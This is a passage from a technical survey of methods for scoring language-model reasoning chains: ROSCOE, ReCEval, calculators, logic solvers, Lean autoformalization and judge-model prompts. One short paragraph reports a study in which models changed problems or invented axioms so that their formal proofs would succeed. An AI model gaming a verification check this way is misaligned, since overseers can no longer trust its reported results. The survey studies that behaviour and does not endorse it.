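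In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They made a harder version of EntailmentBank by placing the errors in intermediate conclusions, and ran ROSCOE on it with the tuned embeddings. The table compares their results with those of the original test, using the best score in each family.

| Family | Negation, original test | Negation, harder test | Invented step, original test | Invented step, harder test |
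|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Logical inference | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The similarity family loses more than half its correlation on both errors. A negated conclusion is a worse mistake than a miscopied premise, but these scores are much less likely to detect it.

### What contradiction scores miss

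The logical inference family still detected negation in the harder test because an entailment model is trained to recognise when two statements cannot both be true. It reached only 0.20 for invented steps and 0.16 for swaps. An invented step usually doesn't contradict anything, so adding "The owner paints the henhouse" to a chain about the eggs shouldn't lower either consistency score.

The design also limits which errors these scores can detect, however good the entailment model is. Chain A says, "She has 16 - 7 = 8 eggs left." Checking this step against the problem requires the 16 from the problem's first sentence and the 3 and 4 from its second. Source-Consistency compares the step with one sentence at a time, and neither sentence alone rules out 8 remaining eggs. Chain A therefore passes unless the entailment model detects the faulty subtraction within the step. On MATH, the correlation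 for a changed number was 0.22 for Source-Consistency and 0.15 for Self-Consistency.

Entailment models also make plain mistakes. In one e-SNLI example, the source describes people standing in line for beer and curry, and the claim is that people are standing in line. The chain rejects the claim on the grounds that the people are not just standing in line. Golovneva and colleagues consider this a clear contradiction of the source, but the chain's Source-Consistency score was 0.976. They found many faulty e-SNLI chains with scores as high as 0.98 and many sound ones with scores as low as 0.

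A low score does not always indicate the problem its name suggests, either. Self-Consistency has a correlation of 0.98 with repetition on GSM8K, although repeating a statement does not contradict it. Only two chains in the set contain a repetition, and both happened to score below 0.362.

### Limits and remaining uses

Golovneva and colleagues call their work a first step and describe most of the correlations with human judgement as moderate. They found that the thresholds vary between datasets and that ProofWriter was difficult because its facts and rules can appear in any order. They leave open whether the scores could help a model answer more questions correctly.

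Prasad and colleagues had FLAN T5-XXL, an open model from Google, write 20 chains for each GSM8K problem and used the scores to pick one. Taking the model's single most likely chain gave 17.3% correct answers. Picking by alignment and similarity gave 17.8%, by repetition 18.6%, and by the logical inference scores 19.0%. The gains are small, and the scores based on closeness to the source gave the smallest.

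The scores can also be nearly identical for models that differ on other measures. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) applied two of them to three versions of a Qwen model answering medical questions: the base model, a version trained on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning. Faithfulness-Step averaged 0.781 for all three, and Informativeness-Step averaged 0.781, 0.781 and 0.782 respectively. The study's measures of medical knowledge and of information gained per step did distinguish the three. The two ROSCOE scores may mostly have measured whether the models wrote about the question they had been asked, which all three did.

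ROSCOE's main advantage is that it needs little computing power. The tuned embedding model has roughly 125 million parameters and GPT-2 Large has 774 million, so the whole suite runs on one ordinary graphics card and sends no data to an outside provider. An Amazon paper, *Rescorer: An Aggregation and Alignment Technique for Building Trust into LLM Reasons*, compared ROSCOE with a language-model scorer on explanations of product classifications. It found that the language model required a lot of computation and that ROSCOE was hard to align with human judgement.

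Researchers still use the suite as a baseline, but not always with the same components. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) reports ROSCOE results with a DeBERTa model for entailment and a small BERT model for grammar, so its figures may not match those from papers that used the original components. Even with identical components, the embedding-based scores varied by about 0.01 from run to run until Golovneva and colleagues fixed the random seed.

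The names also vary. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists Source-Consistency as "discourse_representation" and Self-Consistency as "coherence_step_vs_step", and describes both as probabilities of contradiction, for which lower would be better. It also includes worst-step versions of Grammar and Perplexity-Step, which are not among the 18 ROSCOE scores. Meta released the code in ParlAI, a repository that has been read-only since 3 November 2023, so users have to maintain the code themselves.

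Separate scores can also indicate the kind of fault, which a single overall grade cannot. For repetition and padding, a low score is a good reason to check the pair of steps that caused it. The names of the other scores are less reliable guides to the fault. On the model-written chains, Self-Consistency was among the strongest scores for six of the seven error types that Golovneva and colleagues could analyse, so a low value suggests an error but not which type. In practice, that score is useful for choosing which chains a person or a stronger model should read first.

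## Checking whether each step follows: entailment, information gain and logic solvers

A step scores well on ROSCOE's alignment measures if it resembles the problem, and on its contradiction measures if it contradicts nothing. Neither requires the step to follow from what came before. ReCEval (Prasad et al., 2023) adds that requirement by treating a reasoning chain as an informal proof. Each step should be correct, meaning it follows from the available information, and informative, meaning it helps derive the chain's answer. Other researchers have made the test stricter by translating steps into formal logic, which a program can check exactly.

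### Splitting a step into claims

A step often contains both a conclusion and the reasons for it. In one GSM8K chain, a step states that some boots cost 5 dollars more than two pairs of heels together, so the boots cost 99 + 5 = 104 dollars. ReCEval splits such a step into claims, which Prasad and colleagues call reasoning content units. It uses a semantic role labelling model, which marks who does what to whom in a sentence, to find groups of subject, verb and object. ReCEval then keeps a non-overlapping set of these groups.

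Simple rules then separate premises from conclusions. The last claim in a sentence is normally the conclusion, and the others are premises. If the sentence contains "since" or "because", the claim right after that word is a premise, even if it comes last.

The result depends on how the chain is worded. "She has 16 - 7 = 8 eggs left", from Chain A, is a single claim with no stated premise. If the step were worded "She uses 7 eggs, so she has 8 eggs left", it would have one premise and one conclusion.

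### Entailment and contradiction

To check a step internally, an entailment model reads its premises together and estimates the probability that the conclusion follows:

entailment score = P(the step's premises entail its conclusion)

A conclusion that the premises neither support nor contradict gets a low score, so this is a test of validity in the strong sense.

The entailment score can be too strict for ordinary prose. In the step about the boots, the 99 comes from earlier in the chain, so the stated premise does not entail a price of $104. "She uses 7 eggs" does not entail that 9 are left, because only the source gives the number laid. A correct step and a faulty one could therefore both score badly.

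To check a step against everything earlier, the model compares its conclusion with each sentence of the source and each earlier conclusion:

contradiction score = 1 - the highest probability of contradiction in any of these pairs

This is nearly the same calculation as in ROSCOE's consistency scores, but it leaves out the premises of earlier steps, which mostly repeat the source.

For each type of score, the chain gets the score of its weakest step. If three steps have entailment scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, the chain scores 0.30. ReCEval reports correctness and informativeness separately.

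Prasad and colleagues compared ReCEval with ROSCOE's similarity score on a science explanation. The source states that moons orbit planets and that Earth is a planet, and the chain concludes that the moon orbits Earth. When they changed the conclusion to its opposite, ReCEval's score fell from 0.91 to 0.25, while ROSCOE's fell only from 0.86 to 0.67.

### Pointwise V-information

ReCEval's other scores measure how much a piece of text helps a language model to predict another piece. Standard information theory is a poor tool for this, because it assumes an ideal reasoner. The egg problem already determines the answer of 18 dollars, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from any step of a solution. V-information instead measures how much a limited family of models, called V, can extract from a text. For a text X and a target Y:

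- H(Y | X) = the lowest average of -log f[x](y) that any model f in V can reach
- V-information = H(Y | no text) - H(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to y after reading x. Pointwise V-information, or PVI, applies the same idea to a single pair of texts:

PVI(x → y) = log g[x](y) - log g′[no text](y)

The model g learns to predict y from x, and g′ learns to predict y without x. The result is positive if x makes y more probable and negative if x makes y less probable.

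One of the two ways ReCEval uses PVI is as a more lenient alternative to entailment. PVI measures how much a step's premises help the model generate the step's conclusion, so a step can pass with a premise missing if the stated premises make the conclusion easier to predict.

The second use is the information-gain score, which measures how much a step helps the model to predict the chain's final answer, a:

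information gain of step i = log g[steps 1 … i](a) - log g[steps 1 … i-1](a)

Suppose a model assigned the following probabilities to Chain A's answer of 16 dollars. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are to base 2.

| Text the model has read | Probability of "16 dollars" | Information gain of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.05 | |
| She uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. | 0.10 | log(0.10 / 0.05) = 1 |
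| She has 16 - 7 = 8 eggs left. | 0.40 | log(0.40 / 0.10) = 2 |
| She earns 8 * 2 = 16 dollars. | 0.80 | log(0.80 / 0.40) = 1 |
| She earns 8 * 2 = 16 dollars. (repeated) | 0.80 | log(0.80 / 0.80) = 0 |

The repeated step correctly gets a gain of zero. But the step with the error has the highest gain, because the wrong 8 leads to the wrong 16. If the chain had correctly stated that 9 eggs were left and still ended with 16 dollars, the correct step might have lowered the probability of that answer from 0.10 to 0.02, a gain of about -2.3. Information gain therefore measures how much a step helps to reach the chain's own answer, not whether the step or the answer is correct.

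A GSM8K example has the same problem. The task is to find the total inner volume of three boxes with inch-thick walls. The chain ignores the walls, reaches 360 cubic inches instead of 72, and finishes by multiplying 360 by 1. Its information-gain score is only 0.12, probably because of the pointless multiplication. But a chain's score is that of its weakest step, so every step counted as informative even though the answer was wrong.

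The information-gain score detects padding better than ROSCOE's repetition scores do. It gives 0.68 to the sound chain about potted plants, in which nearly every sentence has the same form, and ranks it above the chain about boxes. ROSCOE ranks the boxes chain higher, with a repetition score of 0.46 compared with 0.01 for the plants.

Even a good reasoning chain can contain steps with no measurable information gain. Prasad and colleagues counted the chains in which every step had a positive gain, then repeated the count using runs of two or three consecutive steps instead of single steps.

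| Chains from EntailmentBank | Every step | Every two steps | Every three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 72.7% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| With a repeated step | 36.4% | 69.4% | 80.7% |
| With a paraphrased step | 35.3% | 70.5% | 81.4% |
| With an irrelevant step | 38.6% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

A rule that rejected any chain with a step of zero or negative information gain would reject about 27% of the human-written chains and accept more than a third of the padded ones. The scale of the gain also varies between problems, so a threshold that works for one question may not work for another.

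### Results on inserted errors

Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval on their harder version of EntailmentBank. Its invented statements come from the distractors that EntailmentBank supplies with each question, so they share more words with the problem than sentences from another problem would. The next table gives Somers' D for each correctness score and the best ROSCOE result.

| Inserted error | Entailment | PVI within the step | Contradiction | Best ROSCOE family |
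|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conclusion (hallucination) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Negated conclusion | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Conclusion swapped with a premise | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The published summary reports only the best ReCEval score in each row, so the 0.89 and 0.88 come from different metrics. The PVI score that detects invented conclusions barely detects negated ones. Given the premises, a language model is nearly as likely to generate "the moon does not orbit Earth" as the true conclusion, because the words are nearly the same. Of the three scores, only the entailment score detects both errors well.

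All three scores detect swaps poorly. After a swap in the egg problem, a step might read "She has 9 eggs left, so she uses 7 eggs." Both claims are true and closely related, and only the direction of the argument has changed.

Among steps that were padding, information gain detected paraphrases slightly better than ROSCOE (0.68 against 0.64) and irrelevant steps clearly better (0.67 against 0.54), but ROSCOE detected exact repetitions better (0.83 against 0.66).

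ReCEval's lead was much smaller on the original, easier version of the test, where it scored 0.89 against 0.85 for hallucinations and 0.94 against 0.92 for negation. Its main advantage is in detecting errors that can't be found by comparison with the source.

### Results on model-written chains

The next table gives the results for the 200 GSM8K chains that experts had marked for ROSCOE. "Correctness" is the best of the three correctness scores.

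| Human judgement | Chains with the error | ReCEval correctness | ReCEval information gain | Best ROSCOE family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Logical deduction | 57 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

ReCEval leads in most rows, but usually by only 0.02 to 0.04. With 56 faulty chains out of 200, the correlation for an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.09. The correlations are also far below those for inserted errors. On DROP, where fewer than a fifth of the chains have more than one step, ReCEval's correlation with overall quality is 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the next best score.

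In this comparison, ROSCOE's four groups of scores have correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 with overall quality. The maximum of 0.638 in ROSCOE's own paper is much higher because it is the correlation with redundancy. Prasad and colleagues also used ROSCOE's tuned embeddings, whereas its best result for overall quality, 0.32, came from untuned ones. Against that version of ROSCOE, ReCEval's lead would be 0.04 instead of 0.08.

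The arithmetic row is unreliable because it is based on only seven chains. None of its figures is statistically significant, and ROSCOE's 0.44 comes from a repetition score that does not check calculations. Prasad and colleagues say they did not design their metrics for arithmetic and that a calculator would probably handle it better.

### Step size, earlier steps and hand-marked claims

Several further experiments show which parts of ReCEval matter most. They all use the development set of the harder EntailmentBank data, so their figures differ slightly from the test results.

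The quality of the split into claims has a large effect. Prasad and colleagues took correct claims and premises from EntailmentBank's human-made trees, which show which facts support each conclusion.

| Score and source of the claims | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, automatic split | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Entailment, hand-marked claims | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Contradiction, no split | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
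| Contradiction, automatic split | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Contradiction, hand-marked claims | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The entailment score rises by 0.10 to 0.18 when people mark the claims by hand, so much of the automatic version's error comes from preparing the text, not from the entailment model. But few datasets have trees of hand-marked claims, and a user who had them would already have a reference solution.

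The best amount of earlier text to include depends on the score. The contradiction score works best with all the earlier steps. Its correlation for negation was 0.79 with only the previous step, 0.84 with two steps and 0.90 with all of them. The entailment score got worse when the model's input included earlier steps as well as the step's own premises. Its correlation for hallucinations fell from 0.71 to 0.52 with one earlier step and to 0.56 with two. The extra text seems to interfere with the entailment model. However, EntailmentBank steps usually state their own premises, so this result may not hold for arithmetic chains, where a step often relies on a number from several lines earlier.

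Comparing the conclusion with all the earlier text as one passage, instead of one sentence at a time, made little difference to the contradiction score, though it helped slightly with swaps (0.22 against 0.16). In principle, a single passage lets the model combine facts from several sentences, which it would have to do to reject Chain A's claim that 8 eggs remain.

Information gain worked better with two earlier steps (0.70 for repeated steps) than with one or all of them (0.65 each), so Prasad and colleagues used two in their main tests. They suggest that a padded step is easier to detect when the text lacks some of the information needed for the answer.

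The results also depend on what counts as a step. For swaps, the best correlation was 0.38 when each sentence was a step, 0.28 when each claim was, and 0.13 when the whole chain was. Treating each claim as a step separates premises from their conclusions, while treating the whole chain as one step means the check covers only the final conclusion.

The main version of information gain needs no reference solution at scoring time, but it uses a T5 model trained on human-written reasoning chains. A larger model may not need that training. GPT-2 XL reached 0.65 to 0.67 for the three kinds of padding with the training and 0.58 to 0.60 without it, while LLaMA-7B reached 0.68 to 0.70 without it.

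All of these scores assume that the text contains the knowledge needed to judge a step. If a step relies on unstated general knowledge, the score depends on what the underlying model has learned.

### Checking arithmetic with a calculator

A short program can check arithmetic exactly. It finds each equation in the chain, recalculates the left side and compares the result with the number on the right. These are the results for the three solutions to the egg problem.

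| Chain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 4 = 7, correct | 16 - 7 = 8, wrong (9) | 8 * 2 = 16, correct |
| B | 16 - 3 = 13, correct | 13 - 4 = 9, correct | no equation |
| C | 3 + 4 = 8, wrong (7) | 16 - 8 = 9, wrong (8) | 9 * 2 = 18, correct |

The calculator passes Chain B, rejects the other two and finds the first error in each. The overlap measures ranked these chains in the wrong order even when given a reference solution. A practical version of the calculator needs rules for rounding, percentages and fractions, so that it accepts steps such as "10 / 3 = 3.33".

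But a calculator cannot check whether an equation is the right one for the problem. Suppose a chain leaves out the eggs the owner eats: "16 - 4 = 12 eggs are left. 12 * 2 = 24 dollars." Both equations are correct, but the answer is wrong. The calculator also skips any calculation written in words, such as the last step of Chain B.

Arithmetic errors are rare in the human-judged GSM8K data, probably in part because the chains contain markers that let software fill in the results of calculations. Chains from a model without this help may contain more of them. Even so, a calculator is best used as a first check, since it only catches arithmetic errors.

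### Translating steps into formal logic

A logic solver can check both the calculation and its connection to the problem. First, a language model translates the text into formulas. For the egg problem, the source might become "left = 16 - 3 - 4", and the faulty step above would become "left = 12". The solver then answers two questions:

- Can the established facts and the new claim all be true? If not, the claim contradicts the facts.
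- Can the facts be true and the claim false? If not, the claim follows from them.

Here the answer to the first question is no, so the step is a contradiction. If both answers are yes, the facts neither prove nor disprove the claim. Ansari and Liza applied the same kind of check to human-written solutions and also confirmed that the supporting premises could all be true together. Otherwise, any claim with contradictory premises would pass, because such premises entail everything.

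Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, applied this approach to chains that a model had written about logic puzzles, medicine and tax law. Their system processes a chain one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If the existing vocabulary is too small, it adds new terms and tries again, up to three times. If this fails, the step is untranslatable.
2. The solver Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts the established facts. If it does, the system records a contradiction and leaves the formula out.
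3. Z3 checks whether the formula follows from the established facts. If it does, the step passes.
4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts anything, the language model proposes extra premises from the source or from common sense. Z3 discards any that conflict with the established facts and repeats the check. If the step still does not follow, it is ungrounded.

In one example, the source gives Charlie's birth year as 2005, and a step claims that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot derive this from the birth year alone because it has no rule about age. The language model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then passes.

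The example also shows that a solver uses only the stated premises. It would find the claim that Charlie is at most 15 unsupported, not contradictory, because an age of 10 satisfies both the claim and the new premise. Feng and colleagues say the claim would contradict the new premise, but a solver would report a contradiction only if another premise set a minimum age.

The next table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. A chain passes only if every step passes. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

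| Dataset | Chains | Pass | Pass without added premises | Right answers among chains that pass | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 400 | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 340 | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 367 | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 79% |

Almost no chain passes without added premises, since both people and models leave out facts that seem obvious. On ProofWriter, where the source contains everything needed, passing is strong evidence that the answer is right. On BioASQ, chains that pass have right answers four points more often than chains that fail, a difference well within chance for the roughly 86 chains that passed. The evaluation uses final answers, not labels for each step, so it does not show how many rejected chains had bad reasoning.

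Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. In a ProofWriter puzzle about animals, the chain correctly derives that the mouse visits the rabbit, but adds that only the mouse eats anything, and that it eats the tiger. The solver rejects the step because of this remark, which is unnecessary to the argument and also false, since in the source the rabbit eats the dog. The system labelled the step ungrounded instead of contradictory, apparently because it translates source sentences only when a step needs them.

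Some sentences cannot be expressed in the solver's logic. For example, the system could not translate a tax-law step with the phrase "might be jurisdictional implications", because it described only a possibility. When Feng and colleagues let the model revise its chains using the solver's feedback, contradictions and ungrounded steps became less common, but the share of untranslatable cases hardly changed.

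The added premises are another weak point, because a false premise can make a bad step pass and the solver cannot detect this. A judge model accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset, and considered only 77% to 81% of them necessary.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) describes the same trade-off in legal reasoning. Language models often accept an inference that a solver leaves undecided because the formulas lack an assumption connecting the premise to the conclusion. If a model supplies that assumption, the text may not support it.

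### Checking mathematical steps in Lean

For mathematics, researchers often use Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. *Safe* (2025) has a language model turn a step into a Lean theorem and treats the step as correct if a proof exists. The instructions let the model skip simple, intuitive steps but require it to check every numerical operation, however easy.

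A step may be correct even if the software finds no proof. The theorem may be too hard for the software, or the translation may be faulty. *HERMES* (2025) therefore distinguishes between correct steps, incorrect steps and verification failures, which leave the step's correctness undecided. A metric that counted verification failures as incorrect steps would penalise chains for being hard to formalise.

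### When the translation changes the step

A solver checks only the formulas it receives. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a language model translated proof steps about computer programs into first-order logic, and a manual review found 90 of 108 translations (83.3%) correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, the model would translate every step correctly in 58% of three-step chains and 16% of ten-step chains.

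For scoring, the most harmful translation error is one that repairs a faulty step. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction. In the egg problem, it would happen if the model translated "16 - 7 = 8" as the formula for "16 - 7 = 9". The solver would then accept the wrong step. The opposite error, in which a valid step becomes a false formula, is called error induction.

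To measure both, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from ProcessBench and altered each one so that it should no longer be valid. Eight systems translated the original and altered steps into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. For N pairs of steps:

- error induction rate = original steps whose translation the prover refutes / N
- silent correction rate = altered steps whose translation the prover proves / N
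- failure rate = all steps with no usable translation / 2N
- lower bound on unfaithful translations = half the error induction rate + half the silent correction rate + the failure rate

The total is a lower bound because a translation can change the meaning of a step without changing whether it is true, and because the prover cannot prove or disprove every statement. A high total is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the translations may still be inaccurate when the total is low.

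All four systems trained specifically to translate into Lean often silently corrected invalid steps. Those that handled valid steps best were also the most likely to correct invalid ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. A benchmark of only true statements would not reveal this difference and could favour the translators least suited to finding errors.

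In one of the altered steps, x is a real number and 3ˣ = 5, but the translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premises can't all be true. Any conclusion then follows from them, which is how a small change like this can hide an error.

Steps written by people can cause the same trouble. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that checks students' proofs, and expert reviewers judged how faithfully it handled each step. They found a problem with 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices could not be multiplied. Lean could not compile the faulty statement, and because the system keeps revising a translation until it compiles, it corrected the student's mistake.

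A model that both translates a problem into formal logic and proves it may also change the problem to make the proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that this was rare when a model did both tasks at once. When the tasks were separated, GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises during translation. Comparing the two stages revealed the invented axioms, but a judge model did not detect the mistranslated premises.

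Researchers have proposed several ways to check translations into logic without a human-written formula. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate traffic and wildlife laws into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they are not, at least one translation changed the meaning. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the translations are faithful, particularly when scoring reasoning. If the model corrects a mistaken step in the first translation, the English version will describe the corrected step, and the second formula will match the first.

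*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds numerical tests of each formula and a check for vacuous theorems, whose premises can never all be true. These tests found mistakes that every judge model in the study had missed. A vacuity check would catch the 3ˣ = 5 example, but not a translator that turned "16 - 7 = 8" into "16 - 7 = 9", because the resulting formula is true and its premises are consistent. To find that error, a checker has to compare the formula with the original sentence or run the original equation through a calculator.

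## Asking a language model to judge the steps

A judge model is a general language model prompted to assess reasoning. It can work from the problem and the chain as written, whereas a logic solver needs a formula for every step and an entailment model needs separate premises and conclusions. The prompt determines how much of the chain the judge model assesses at once and what it returns. The table gives the correct outputs for the egg problem, counting steps from 1.

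| Request | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the whole chain from 1 to 5 | low | 5 | low |
| Name the first wrong step | 2 | none | 1 |
| Label every step | correct, wrong, depends on the rule for later steps | all correct | wrong, wrong, depends on the rule for later steps |

Grading the whole chain at once takes one short response from the language model, and the grade can reflect faults that no single step contains. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) describes such faults in chains about satisfiability, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false values meets a set of logical conditions. On problems with no solution, some models tested one assignment after another when they needed to derive a contradiction, though each test could be correct. But a single grade doesn't show where the fault is, so a person who doubts the grade has to reread the whole chain.

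Asking for the first error gives a result that a person can check quickly and avoids debatable labels on later steps, but it misses any second, independent error. Labelling every step gives the most detail but takes the most computation.

The model can return a verdict, a score or a type of error. A verdict is easy to act on, while a score allows ranking but makes disagreement over neighbouring grades more likely. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts grading olympiad solutions from 0 to 7 gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

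In *PHANTOM RECALL*, a study of logic puzzles, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort steps by whether the premise and the conclusion were right. They would call the second step of Chain A a "deductive failure", because it draws a wrong conclusion from a correct premise. The second step of Chain C would be "fortuitous correctness", because it starts from a wrong number of eggs and reaches the right one. GPT-4o matched human annotators 71% of the time. Always answering "sound" would have matched them about half the time, since roughly half the steps were sound.

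### One verdict or a verdict on each step

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a dataset for testing methods that check reasoning chains. Its main part has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, which three language models wrote in answer to questions that need both facts and inference. Annotators gave each step several labels:

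- whether it is relevant to the question
- whether it states a fact, draws an inference or does both
- for a fact, whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports it, partly supports it, contradicts it or does none of these
- for an inference, whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that all the stated facts are true

The last rule separates errors of fact from errors of logic. If a chain gives the wrong population for Texas but then compares it correctly with California's, the comparison counts as correct.

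Thirteen annotators took part, and nearly every chain received five sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. The team set aside another 224 chains (18% of the total) because each had at least one step on whose label no three annotators agreed, so the results below exclude the most disputed cases.

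The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

| Model | Facts: does the paragraph support the step? | Logic: does the step follow? | Whole chain, one verdict | Whole chain, combined step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 | | |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
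| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |

The entailment classifier was the best model for checking facts, although it is much smaller than most of the others. It scored 12 points below even the weakest prompted models on logic. About 80% of the inferences were correct, so always answering "correct" would have scored about 44, only slightly below the classifier's 47.3. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logic. The entailment-based scores in ROSCOE and ReCEval may therefore be unreliable on complex logic.

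Judging each step separately and combining the verdicts beat a single verdict on the whole chain by 13 to 36 points. Part of the gain may come from the combining rule, which rejects a chain if any step is rejected. This makes rejection more likely, and about 80% of the chains were faulty.

Newer models show a less regular pattern. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, with human labels for 1,860 steps. The team asked 23 judge models to name the first error directly, and then to label every step, and worked out the first error from those labels. Labelling every step raised F1 (computed as in ProcessBench) for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, while the smaller Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues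 advise trying both prompts on the judge being used.

### SocREval: three changes to a prompt

He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, studied what a judge should write before it gives a grade. Their plain prompt asked GPT-4 whether a response answered the question "in a well-justified manner" and requested a grade from 1 to 5. It included one worked example. They then made three changes, named after strategies in the Socratic method:

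- Definition: the prompt adds that the grade must reflect both the explanation and the answer.
- Maieutics: the model analyses the response in words before grading it.
- Dialectic: the model first solves the problem itself and takes its own solution into account.

The test used 756 of the chains that experts had marked for ROSCOE. The human ratings of overall quality have five levels, so Somers' D here covers every pair of chains with different human ratings. A judge with five grades gives many chains the same grade, and these ties lower its D. ROSCOE's scores are continuous, so they rarely tie.

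| Metric | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | CosmosQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCEval | 0.36 | | | | |
| ROSCOE, with reference | 0.81 | 0.43 | | | |
| ROSCOE, no reference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| with definition | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| with analysis first | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| with own solution first | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
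| with all three (SocREval) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The ROSCOE and ReCEval rows show the best score from each suite on each dataset, which favours those suites. The full prompt still beat the reference-free scores on all four datasets and roughly matched ROSCOE with references on GSM8K.

Written analysis helped most on e-SNLI, where the task is to explain whether one sentence supports another, and the model's own solution helped most on GSM8K, where the task is to calculate a number. He and colleagues also removed one change at a time from the full prompt. The average fell to 0.56 without the definition, 0.53 without the analysis and 0.51 without the model's own solution.

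On GSM8K, the plain prompt overrated chains with wrong answers, and the full prompt did so less. The experts had rated those chains much lower than chains with right answers, so much of the rise from 0.57 to 0.82 probably comes from recognising wrong answers. A high correlation with "overall quality" on such data is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find a bad step in a chain that reaches the right answer.

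A single grade also reflects some faults better than others. Averaged over the four datasets, SocREval's correlation with missing steps was 0.52, compared with 0.33 for the best reference-free ROSCOE scores. For redundancy, SocREval's correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.69 for ROSCOE.

These results describe GPT-4 as of June 2023, grading chains by versions of GPT-3. Reasoning models now write an analysis before they answer without special instructions, so the second change adds less than it did. The length of that analysis still matters, as Pandit and colleagues found that the F1 of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on single steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

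### When the judge writes its own reference

A judge that solves the problem first in effect writes its own reference. He and colleagues compare the method to using pseudo-references. The metric is still reference-free because its only inputs are the problem and the chain, but a mistake in the judge's own solution can distort the grade.

In one GSM8K problem, Blake runs back and forth along a 100-yard field 15 times. Kelly does so once, then runs to the 40-yard line and back 34 times. The chain counts only one direction of each run, leaves out Kelly's first run and concludes that Blake ran 140 yards farther. The experts rated it 2. When GPT-4 solved the problem first, it also arrived at 140 yards and gave the chain a 4.

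With all three changes to the prompt, GPT-4 arrived at 280 yards and gave the chain a 2, in agreement with the experts. But the correct difference is 80 yards, because GPT-4 also left out Kelly's first run. A judge with a wrong solution can still give a wrong chain the right grade, as long as the two solutions differ. It can also reject a sound chain for the same reason.

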